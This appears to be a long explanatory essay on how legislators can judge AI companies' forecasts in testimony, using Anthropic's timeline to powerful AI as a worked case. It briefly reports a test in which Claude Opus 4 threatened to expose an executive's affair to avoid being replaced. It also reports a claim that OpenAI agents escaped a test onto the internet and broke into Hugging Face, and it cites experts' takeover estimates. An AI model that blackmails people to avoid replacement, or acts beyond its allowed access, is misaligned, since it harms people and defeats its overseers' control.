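# How policymakers should weigh AI developers' own forecasts given to legislatures

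## What developers tell legislatures about the future of AI

Companies that build artificial intelligence regularly tell lawmakers what they expect it to do next. Executives of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have testified to committees of the US Congress since 2023. Other firms in the supply chain, such as Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD, have also testified. These witnesses predict when much more capable systems will arrive, what harm those systems might do, what will happen to jobs, how much electricity the industry will need and what a proposed rule would lead to. Such statements are forecasts because they concern future events or quantities, and people can later check whether they were right.

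Legislators usually have to act before they can check a forecast. A committee voting this session on chip exports or safety testing cannot wait to see whether a witness's prediction about 2028 was right. AI companies know more about their own systems than anyone else does, but they also stand to gain or lose from the vote.

### How forecasts reach lawmakers

A US congressional hearing usually leaves three records of a witness's views. The witness submits a written statement, then speaks briefly and answers questions in person. Members may later send more questions in writing, called questions for the record, and the committee publishes the answers with the hearing.

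A developer's forecast can be worded differently from one legislative record to the next. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, appeared in June 2025 before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Powerful AI is Anthropic's term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most fields and can work autonomously. Eleven weeks later, in his written answers to members, *Questions for the Record* (2025), Clark referred to "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". The dates were nearly the same, but Clark had gone from saying that such systems could be built to saying that Anthropic expected them to emerge. The spoken exchange is in a third document, the hearing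 transcript, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Spoken testimony may also leave out what matters most. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, he dropped his script to tell senators about learning to program in an attic in St. Louis. His forecasts with specific dates were in his prepared statement, which the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) prints after the talk. Developers also use written statements to introduce themselves. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, first told senators that Anthropic, the company he runs, "aims to lead by example" on safety.

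Lawmakers who cannot call a hearing can still write letters. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The remaining channel is the consultation, in which a committee or agency publishes questions, anyone may reply by a given date, and officials commonly publish the replies. A company can set out a forecast at length in its reply without facing follow-up questions.

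Other legislatures use the same channels but have less influence over the people they want to hear from. Altman and Amodei both declined to attend an Australian Senate inquiry into AI in September 2026, though Anthropic asked for another date (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*).

### Five kinds of forecast

The forecasts that get the most attention predict when AI will reach a particular capability. In his 2025 statement, Altman described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, though he conceded that the term is weakly defined. He wrote that he was confident "we'll reach that milestone during President Trump's time in office", which means by January 2029. He contrasted this with the 2016 testimony of his co-founder Greg Brockman, who had put AGI between 10 and 100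 years away. The two forecasts are compatible, since Brockman's range ran from 2026 to 2116.

Forecasts of harm tend to be vaguer, at least in the prepared statements. Altman told the same senators that AGI's capabilities "will also create new risk areas", but did not say how large the risks would be or when they would arise. Clark described an experiment in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told the committee that this was an extreme experimental situation and that Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in the real world, but he called it emblematic of the risk that powerful AI presents. The test is good evidence that a model can behave this way in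 a contrived setting, but the forecast about future systems is Clark's judgement, and he gave no probability for it.

AI executives' written testimony about jobs can differ sharply from the predictions lawmakers attribute to them. Altman wrote in 2025 that robots could take over routine chores by 2027, leaving people more time for "the work and activities they enjoy". Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), a group of nineteen House Democrats, wrote in August that AI chief executives had predicted "levels of unemployment we have not seen since the great depression".

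Developers also forecast their power needs. Clark stated that US industry would need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027 to lead. A month earlier, the cloud company CoreWeave told senators that its 250,000 AI chips, in more than 30 data centres, were using 360 megawatts. Clark's figure is about 140 times as large.

The last kind concerns the effect of an existing rule or one under debate. In September 2025 Clark wrote that large-scale exports of the H20, an Nvidia chip that the government had just decided to license for sale to China, "will surrender America's most critical advantage in AI competition". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had told senators in May that if partner countries could not get American technology, "they will adopt alternatives that may be less advanced today" but would mature. Su was talking about partner countries and Clark about China, so both could be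 right. Still, Su, whose company sells chips, warned about restricting exports, while Clark, whose company competes with Chinese AI developers, warned about allowing them.

### Why lawmakers depend on the companies

Only the firms have some of the evidence behind these forecasts, because developers train and test models for some time before releasing them and never release some of them. In an example from Clark's testimony, public tests had suggested that an updated version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was approaching the best American models, but Anthropic's private tests suggested that it was about six months behind. On one set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, the updated R1 scored about 22 out of 100, compared with more than 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.

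Anthropic keeps such tests private so that other developers cannot train their models to pass them. The reason is sound, but the secrecy means a committee cannot examine the test behind a score. Clark also said that some risks are so hard to test for that they underscore "a need for trust in AI model developers". As a partial remedy, he proposed that the government design and run its own tests. At the time, federal testers examined Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement, and the company alone decided when to release them.

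Developers sometimes don't provide the figures legislators ask for. Senator Edward Markey asked Altman in writing how many gigawatt-hours of energy OpenAI had used to train GPT-4.1. The reply described the company's work on efficiency but gave no number.

AI companies sometimes fail to inform legislators because they don't have the information themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that OpenAI's agents had reached the open internet during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said OpenAI took days to find out. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk of losing control of AI is.

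Legislatures also depend on developers more for some subjects than for others. A developer knows better than anyone what its newest model did last month. It has much less of an advantage on unemployment, where statistical agencies and economists hold the data, or on electricity, where utilities and grid operators do. A witness may cover all three subjects in one statement, but their authority on the model does not extend to the other two.

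Legislatures can also hear from former employees, who can speak more freely than current staff. The council heard three, two of them under subpoena. Among them were Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control", and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. But former employees' inside knowledge becomes outdated after they leave, and people who resign over a danger are likely to rate it higher than colleagues who stay.

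### Forecasts in the politics of autumn 2026

In August, Casar and colleagues wrote to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, to ask for immediate hearings with AI chief executives under oath. One of their two main reasons was that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that models under test had hacked other organisations, and the letter described those incidents in some detail. The other was the unemployment forecast, but the signatories gave no name, figure or date for it. US unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933, so "not since the Great Depression" could mean almost any rate between the two. Members of Congress were using the forecast as grounds for action in a form that nobody could check.

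A month later, on 12 September, Amodei and Altman themselves called for a slowdown in AI development, and Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). They did not say this to a legislature, but it reached one quickly. By 15 September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk of xAI were all seeking more government oversight, according to *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

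Altman had changed his position before. At the May 2023 Senate hearing on AI oversight (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), he openly embraced regulation. By May 2025 he and the other witnesses were urging a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025), and he told senators that ill-considered rules must not leave American AI "slowed down" (Fortune, 2025). In 2025 he had also used the near arrival of AGI to argue for more chips and power plants. A forecast of an imminent leap in capability can support a request to build faster or to slow down, so a lawmaker can accept the forecast without accepting the policy that comes with it.

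On 29 September Trump and a group of technology executives signed a joint commitment under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The same day Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, which would get access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes both sides, who disagreed little about the danger. Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

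By late October, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) had also cited experts who found the AI jobs landscape far more positive than forecast, even in industries considered sensitive to AI. Their findings count against a forecast of mass unemployment by 2026, but are only weak evidence against one for 2030. Because the executives' forecasts lack dates, readers can't tell which of these they made.

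### Accuracy, bias and three other terms

Accuracy is how close a forecast comes to what happens. Bias is a tendency for many forecasts to err in the same direction. Bias in this sense doesn't imply a motive to mislead, since an honest optimist's forecasts can be as biased as a lobbyist's.

Suppose two companies each forecast electricity demand in three regions, and an adviser subtracts the actual demand from each forecast. The figures, in gigawatts, are invented.

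| | Errors | Average size of error | Average error, keeping the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | +10, -10, +2 | 7.3 | +0.7 |
| Company B | +30, +28, +32 | 30 | +30 |

Company A is much more accurate. Company B is badly biased, but its errors are regular enough for the adviser to correct. Subtracting 30 from each of B's forecasts would have left errors of 0, -2 and +2, smaller than A's. If both companies now forecast 100 gigawatts for a fourth region, the adviser might read B's figure as about 70, and A's as 100 give or take 10. Three cases are very little evidence for this correction, and it fails if B learns that legislators subtract 30 and adds another 30 to compensate.

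A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they forecast happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a Senate subcommittee that he would guess there is about a 50 percent chance that AI companies succeed in automating the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. That one outcome cannot show whether he is well calibrated, but a long list of his 50 percent forecasts could, because about half of them should come true if he is. Altman's "confident" and Clark's "could" cannot be checked this way because neither word states a probability.

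A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to guide expectations, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. For Clark's forecast of 50 gigawatts, the class might be earlier forecasts of the power a fast-growing industry would need. If demand reached the forecast in 4 of 20 such cases, the base rate would be 20 percent, and an adviser would start from there before considering what is special about AI. People will disagree about which cases belong in the class. AI may be unlike any earlier technology, but it is much less unusual for a company to forecast the future of its own business to a government that can help or hinder it.

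An adviser should first write a forecast down with a date and a test, because the later steps depend on knowing exactly what the witness predicted. The adviser should then consider what the witness gains from being believed, how similar forecasts turned out in other industries, and how AI developers' earlier forecasts turned out. Next, the adviser should compare the forecast with those of people who have no stake in the outcome. Only after these steps can the adviser adjust the number and decide what action it justifies. When the date arrives, the adviser scores the forecast. If it has failed, or the company has changed its mind in the meantime, the committee asks the witness to correct the record.

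## Writing down a forecast so that it can be checked

An adviser can check a forecast only after deciding what would count as it coming true, and testimony rarely makes this clear. A witness has only a few minutes, wants to make an impression and has good reason to leave room for error, so a forecast that sounds definite at the hearing may fit almost any later outcome. The adviser can find these gaps by filling in a one-page record with six fields on the day of the hearing, while there is still time to ask the witness about them.

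The table applies the six fields to the statement that Clark gave the House committee in June 2025.

| Field | What goes in it | Clark's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What will happen | Powerful AI "could be buildable" |
| Definition | The meaning of any term that people could read differently | "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
| Date | The last day on which the event would still count | "by late 2026 or early 2027" |
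| Probability | A number from 0 to 100 percent | No number, only "could" |
| Condition | Whatever must hold for the forecast to apply | None |
| Evidence | The measurement or document that will settle the forecast, and who will produce it | None |

The adviser should first copy the witness's exact words and leave blank any detail the witness did not give. Guesses about what the witness meant should go in a separate column, under the adviser's name. An adviser who notes only "powerful AI by early 2027" records a possibility as a prediction, and may later accuse Clark of an error he did not make.

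"Buildable" is the hardest word in the statement to check. If a company builds powerful AI by early 2027, Clark was right. If nobody does, he can still say that somebody could have with more chips or a larger budget, so the forecast is hard to refute. The adviser should therefore first ask whether Clark would accept "built" instead.

The definition is weak too, since nobody can test a model against an image of a country of geniuses. Three months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had given a fuller one to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Under that definition, a powerful AI system would match Nobel Prize winners, work on its own for days or even weeks, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Clark's testimony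 did not refer the committee to this definition, so a member who had only the hearing record could not know about the demanding last requirement.

### One forecast in several wordings

Anthropic stated its forecast at least five times in a year, and the strength of the claim varied. It goes back to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* of October 2024, in which he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. The March 2025 submission has two versions. In one, such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the other, a few paragraphs earlier, powerful AI "will be built during this Administration". On its website, Anthropic then announced the submission with the words "we expect", and credited the forecast to Amodei's essay. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, noticed the mismatch in November 2025 in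 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

| When and where | Wording | Latest date it allows |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei's essay | "could" | None |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission | "could emerge as soon as" | None |
| March 2025, the same submission | "will be built" | January 2029 |
| March 2025, Anthropic's announcement | "we expect" | Early 2027 |
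| June 2025, Clark's testimony | "could be buildable by" | Early 2027 |
| September 2025, Clark's written answers | "we expect" | December 2027 |

The phrase "as soon as" gives an earliest date but no latest one, so powerful AI arriving in 2035 would be consistent with it. In his written answer of September 2025, Clark gave a window that ends in December 2027, about half a year later than the window he gave in June. He also wrote "very powerful AI systems" in that answer, and a reader cannot tell whether he meant the term Anthropic had defined.

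The formal submission was more cautious than its announcement, and Clark's "expect" came in a paragraph urging Congress to keep chips from China. Staff who know only the website or the written answers will think Anthropic made a firmer forecast than the one it gave the White House. The adviser should record each version separately and ask the company which one it stands by.

### How people read "could" and "expect"

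Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that wrote national intelligence estimates, described the trouble with vague words for probability in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

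Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6. On his chart, "possible" covered everything between impossibility and certainty. By that standard, Clark's "could" is consistent with any probability above zero.

A published scale helps less than Kent hoped. On the scale the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) used in its 2007 reports, "very likely" meant a probability above 90 percent. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from those reports and asked what probability each conveyed. They reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) that readers' estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they could consult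 its scale, and varied with their views on climate change. The team repeated the work in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the numbers beside the words.

These studies concern climate and intelligence reports, but a committee is likely to have the same difficulty with AI. Members who already worry about the technology will take "could" to mean a higher probability than other members will, and each may leave the hearing believing that the witness agreed with them. The witness can easily prevent this by giving a numerical probability alongside the word.

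Without a stated probability, an outsider has to guess how likely the forecaster thinks the outcome is. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt took "we expect" to mean more than 50 percent and "could" to mean perhaps more than 25 percent. He thought "will be built during this Administration" implied about 80 percent by January 2029. He settled on 50 percent by early 2027 for his own test. If powerful AI has not arrived by then, a forecaster who meant 80 percent has much more to explain than one who meant 25 percent.

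### A version that can fail

Greenblatt then tried to specify what powerful AI could do, based on Amodei's description, which also includes millions of copies of the system running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He listed three abilities. The first is to carry out AI research and development with no human help, or almost none, at least about as fast as human staff would. The second is to do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely, for any one company or laboratory in most fields. The third is to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States.

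He set the deadline at the start of July 2027. "Early 2027" most naturally means the first four months of the year, but he charitably allowed six. A company might keep such a system to itself, so he did not require a public release, though he expected strong public evidence soon after the system existed. He also invited Anthropic to correct him if he had misread the forecast.

Even this careful test is ambiguous. Greenblatt wrote that the forecast clearly fails if AI systems "obviously don't seem capable of any of these" by the deadline. That could mean that the forecast fails only if AI has none of the three abilities, or that it fails if AI lacks any one of them. He treated the automation of AI research as the minimum, and as the ability that company staff could most easily judge, so it is safest to judge the forecast by that ability alone. Stated so that it can fail, the forecast is that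 there is a 50 percent chance that by 1 July 2027 some AI company will have a system that can do essentially all of the company's AI research without people, at least as fast as its staff could.

Greenblatt thought this had about a 6 percent chance of happening. His main argument relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that real work inside AI companies is messier than METR's tests, so he halved the figure to 8 hours, or one working day, and a system that succeeds half the time at one-day tasks is far from replacing a research department.

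He also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might raise the pace of AI progress by only about 70 percent, because research also depends on experiments and the chips to run them. A breakthrough could overturn the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large came about once a decade.

The opposing argument was that AI could barely do independent software work 18 months earlier, so the trend had a short history and might not hold. Greenblatt had some sympathy with this. He gave a 15 percent chance that AI would make engineers at AI companies more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026, and called even a 6 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027 very concerning.

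### Markers for 2026

A legislature that waited until July 2027 to learn whether the forecast was right would have no time to act on it. Anthropic had published almost nothing about what to expect in the meantime, so Greenblatt worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He started with the scenario *AI 2027*, which put that level of ability 27 months beyond what AI could do in late 2025. Only 17 months remained, so he compressed the scenario to about 60 percent of its original length.

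| 2026 | Speed of research engineers, compared with no AI | Tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | Those that take an engineer a day |
| June | Almost 3 times | Those that take two weeks |
| September | 5 times | Those that take many months |
| December | AI does essentially all research engineering | All of them |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row, so the year was a fair test between two views, although the markers are his reconstruction and Anthropic never endorsed them. He chose speed and task length as markers because he thought the share of code that AI writes, which Amodei had forecast in 2025, was a poor guide to how much useful work gets done.

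### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

The forecast is still open, and the evidence of 2026 has moved towards Anthropic's view without reaching it.

Task length ran well ahead of the trend. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought this far too low. By June, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR had put a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests could measure. Halving these figures, as Greenblatt does, gives about 6 hours in March and at least 8 in June. The March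 figure is a little short of his marker for that month. The June figure is far short of two weeks, but a test that tops out at 16 hours could not have detected a two-week horizon.

The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute, calculated that eight times the code implies that researchers' effective output had more than doubled. Surveys deserve particular caution. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in an earlier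 Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed.

In the same period, Anthropic and Redwood Research drew opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a staff speed-up about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that it would take a speed-up to around five times normal speed. In August, Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

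Three months later, outsiders reached a different view. Anthropic had let METR's researchers examine its internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

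Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what this implies for the people doing the research. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten times. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

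If accurate, a tenfold speed-up is beyond Greenblatt's September marker of five and close to the outcome he had given a 15 percent chance. But Cotra called the figure very uncertain, and the staff reports have the same weakness as the March poll. METR's own finding is firmer, but a committee cannot fully examine it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to keep other developers from learning how to go faster.

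Greenblatt's test depends on autonomy, and AI is much further from meeting that standard. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how much of the company's research AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave the details in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records in July, sorted them into categories and used Claude to rate how far AI had taken over each one. In August Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

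Greenblatt's test requires a figure near 100 percent, with people hardly involved, by July 2027. Whether 26 percent is close depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches about 51 percent in February 2027. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then flattens near 100 percent, reaches about 92 percent by then. Two measurements are not enough to tell which curve is right. Claude also did the rating, so a committee should want an outside body to repeat the measurement before relying on it.

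Greenblatt stated in advance that if by June 2026 AI was making research engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks several weeks long, he would raise his estimate of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 percent to perhaps 15. He added that even if AI had taken over all engineering at AI companies by the end of 2026, powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not. The speed condition may well have been met, the task-length condition was not measured, and AI has not taken over all engineering. An adviser who follows his reasoning exactly would therefore put the forecast between 6 and 15 percent. METR's later assessment may justify a higher figure, but by his reasoning it would still be below 50 percent. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, but half of that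 year falls after the deadline.

These forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Clark did not state that condition in June 2025, and Amodei has since called for a slowdown. If developers hold back in early 2027 and powerful AI does not arrive, Clark could fairly say that circumstances had changed, and a critic could fairly reply that he never made the forecast conditional. An agreed entry in the condition field would have prevented this dispute.

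### Six questions for the witness

A member can get most of a usable record with six questions, in the hearing or in writing afterwards.

1. What will the system be able to do that no system can do today? A good answer names a job, such as running the company's own research for a month without its researchers.
2. On what date, if it has not happened, will you say that you were wrong? "Early 2027" should become a day.
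3. What is the chance, as a percentage, that it happens by that date, and what is the chance that it happens within two years after that? The second number separates a witness who thinks the event will come late from one who doubts it will come at all.
4. What has to go right first? The witness should mention chips, electricity and money if the forecast depends on them, and say whether a slowdown or a new law would cancel it.
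5. Which measurement will settle the matter, who will make it, and will this committee see the result? After METR's experience, a member should ask about redactions before the work starts, and whether the committee can see the full version in private.
6. If you are right, what should we see six months from now? This gives the committee a marker like Greenblatt's, but one that the witness chose.

Clark has publicly put a number on a forecast, which some witnesses will say they cannot do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he told reporters there was at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. That forecast has an event, a date and a number, and the event is close to the automation of AI research in Greenblatt's test. If Clark meant a figure near 60 percent, his figure for the middle of 2027 must be lower, which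 fits the "could" in his testimony better than the "expect" in his written answers. The committee could write to him, quote the newer forecast and ask for the condition and the evidence that would settle it.

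## What the speaker gains from being believed

A witness may make a forecast with a clear date and a clear test because it is true, or because the company benefits if legislators believe it. Before giving the forecast any weight, an adviser has to estimate how likely the witness would have been to make it even if it were false. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, and they distinguish statements the listener has to take on trust from evidence the listener can check.

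### Statements that cost nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. When their interests differ, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

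In a hypothetical case, a company knows how much new generating capacity its data centres need. The committee knows only that the figure lies between 0 and 100 gigawatts, with every value equally likely, and wants to approve exactly what the company needs. The company wants 10 gigawatts more than it needs, as a reserve that others will pay for. If the committee believed the company's figure, the company would overstate its need by 10 gigawatts. If the committee subtracted 10 to correct for this, the company would overstate it by 20, so the committee cannot rely on any exact figure the company gives.

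A rougher statement can be believed. Suppose the company reports only "low" or "high", and the committee reads "low" as 0 to 30 gigawatts and "high" as 30 to 100, then approves the midpoint, 15 or 65. A company that needs 20 wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "low". A company that needs 40 wants 50, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully reports "high". The committee learns something, though much less than the company knows. If the company wanted 25 gigawatts or more above its needs, the committee would learn nothing, because the company would report "high" whatever the truth.

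An adviser who follows this reasoning would treat Clark's figure of 50 gigawatts as fair evidence that the industry needs much more power, but as weak evidence that it needs 50 gigawatts rather than 35.

According to lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender of a message can be completely honest if both sides want the same action, but the message carries no information if their interests are directly opposed. Developers and legislators are usually somewhere between these extremes, depending on the subject. Both want to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but they may want opposite things from a bill on liability, so the same witness can deserve a lot of trust on the first subject and very little on the second.

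*Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) surveys laboratory experiments on cheap talk, in which senders commonly reveal more than the theory predicts, given their interests. One explanation is that people dislike lying. This is some reason to trust a witness's spontaneous answers, but less reason to trust a written statement that a company's lawyers and lobbyists have edited.

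### Evidence that the committee can check

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a different case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), in which the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose companies have safety scores between 0 and 100, and the committee assumes that a silent company has an average score of 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. The committee now knows that the silent companies are below 50 and assumes they average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until the committee assumes that any silent company has the worst possible score.

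A committee can treat a company's silence as a sign of unfavourable evidence only if it knows that the evidence exists, knows which result the company would like, and can see no innocent reason for secrecy. Senator Markey's question about the energy used to train GPT-4.1 comes close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI could presumably have estimated the figure but did not give one, so a sceptical reader should lean towards a high number. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are harder to interpret, because the company had another reason for them, to avoid helping competitors. The committee should ask to see that evidence in private before drawing any conclusion.

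Milgrom and Roberts also found that a less sceptical listener can still reach the right decision if the speakers have opposed interests, because one of them will want to reveal whatever the other hides. Su and Clark were such a pair on chip exports, but Congress had no such pair on infrastructure at the Senate hearing of May 2025. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) lists the witnesses as the heads of OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft. All four companies buy, sell or rent computing capacity, so none had much reason to tell senators that the country needed less of it.

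### How far a statement should move a belief

Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a proposed testing rule would delay new AI models by six months. A company that opposes the rule then testifies that it would cause this delay. The adviser estimates a 90 percent chance that the company would say this if it were true and a 60 percent chance if it were false.

In 1,000 such hearings, the claim would be true in 200, and the company would make it in 180 of those. It would be false in the other 800, and the company would make it in 480 of those. The committee would therefore hear the claim 660 times, and it would be true in 180 of those cases, or 27 percent. The testimony raises the adviser's belief in the claim from 20 percent to 27 percent.

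Now suppose that a company supporting the rule admits that the rule would cause the delay. The admission hurts the company's own case, so the adviser estimates that the company would make it with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. In 1,000 hearings, the committee would hear a true admission 100 times and a false one 80 times. The probability that the claim is true therefore rises to 100 out of 180, or 56 percent.

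The second company is less likely to speak up even when the claim is true, but its statement is much stronger evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely a company is to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false. That ratio is 1.5 for the opponent and 5 for the supporter. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

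If the company that opposes the rule does not mention a delay, an adviser should lower the probability of one from 20 percent to about 6, because the company would almost certainly have mentioned a real delay. A second opponent who predicts a delay for the same reasons as the first adds little evidence. An adviser who treats the second claim as independent will raise the probability from 27 percent to 36, when the right figure may still be close to 27.

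The adviser has to guess the probabilities and should try several. If the opponent would make a false claim 80 percent of the time, belief rises from 20 percent to only 22 percent. If the figure is 30 percent, belief rises to 43 percent. Belief rises in both cases, so an adviser who concludes that a claim is probably false because a lobbyist made it has overcorrected.

### Which way a developer's interest pushes

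| Forecast | Usual direction of the developer's interest | Statement that would cost the developer something |
|---|---|---|
| When a capability will arrive | Earlier, to attract investors, staff and government support | A later date than the company gave before |
| Harm | Disputed | An account of harm or a near miss involving its own model |
| Jobs | More automation when selling to employers, fewer losses when speaking to legislators | A figure and a date for job losses, given under oath |
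| Electricity | Higher, if others pay for unused capacity | An offer to pay for whatever it does not use |
| Effect of a rule | Higher costs for rules on itself, greater benefits from rules on its rivals | An admission that a rule it opposes would be cheap |

These are tendencies, and each has an opposing incentive. Forecasting an early date for powerful AI helps a company raise money, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told senators in 2024 that companies were raising billions of dollars to build AGI (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). But an early date also makes strict regulation more likely, so a company that wants to avoid such regulation has some reason to forecast a later one.

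When a developer forecasts electricity demand, the adviser should ask who pays if the forecast is too high. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company with such commitments loses money when it overestimates demand, so its contracts are better evidence than its testimony. But it has much less to lose from overestimating what a public utility should build.

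In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress and the states that the technology for paying unemployment benefits was "not sufficiently prepared for a large labor market shock" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Unusually, the company was warning about the effects of its own product, although the states would pay for the remedy.

### The dispute over risk warnings

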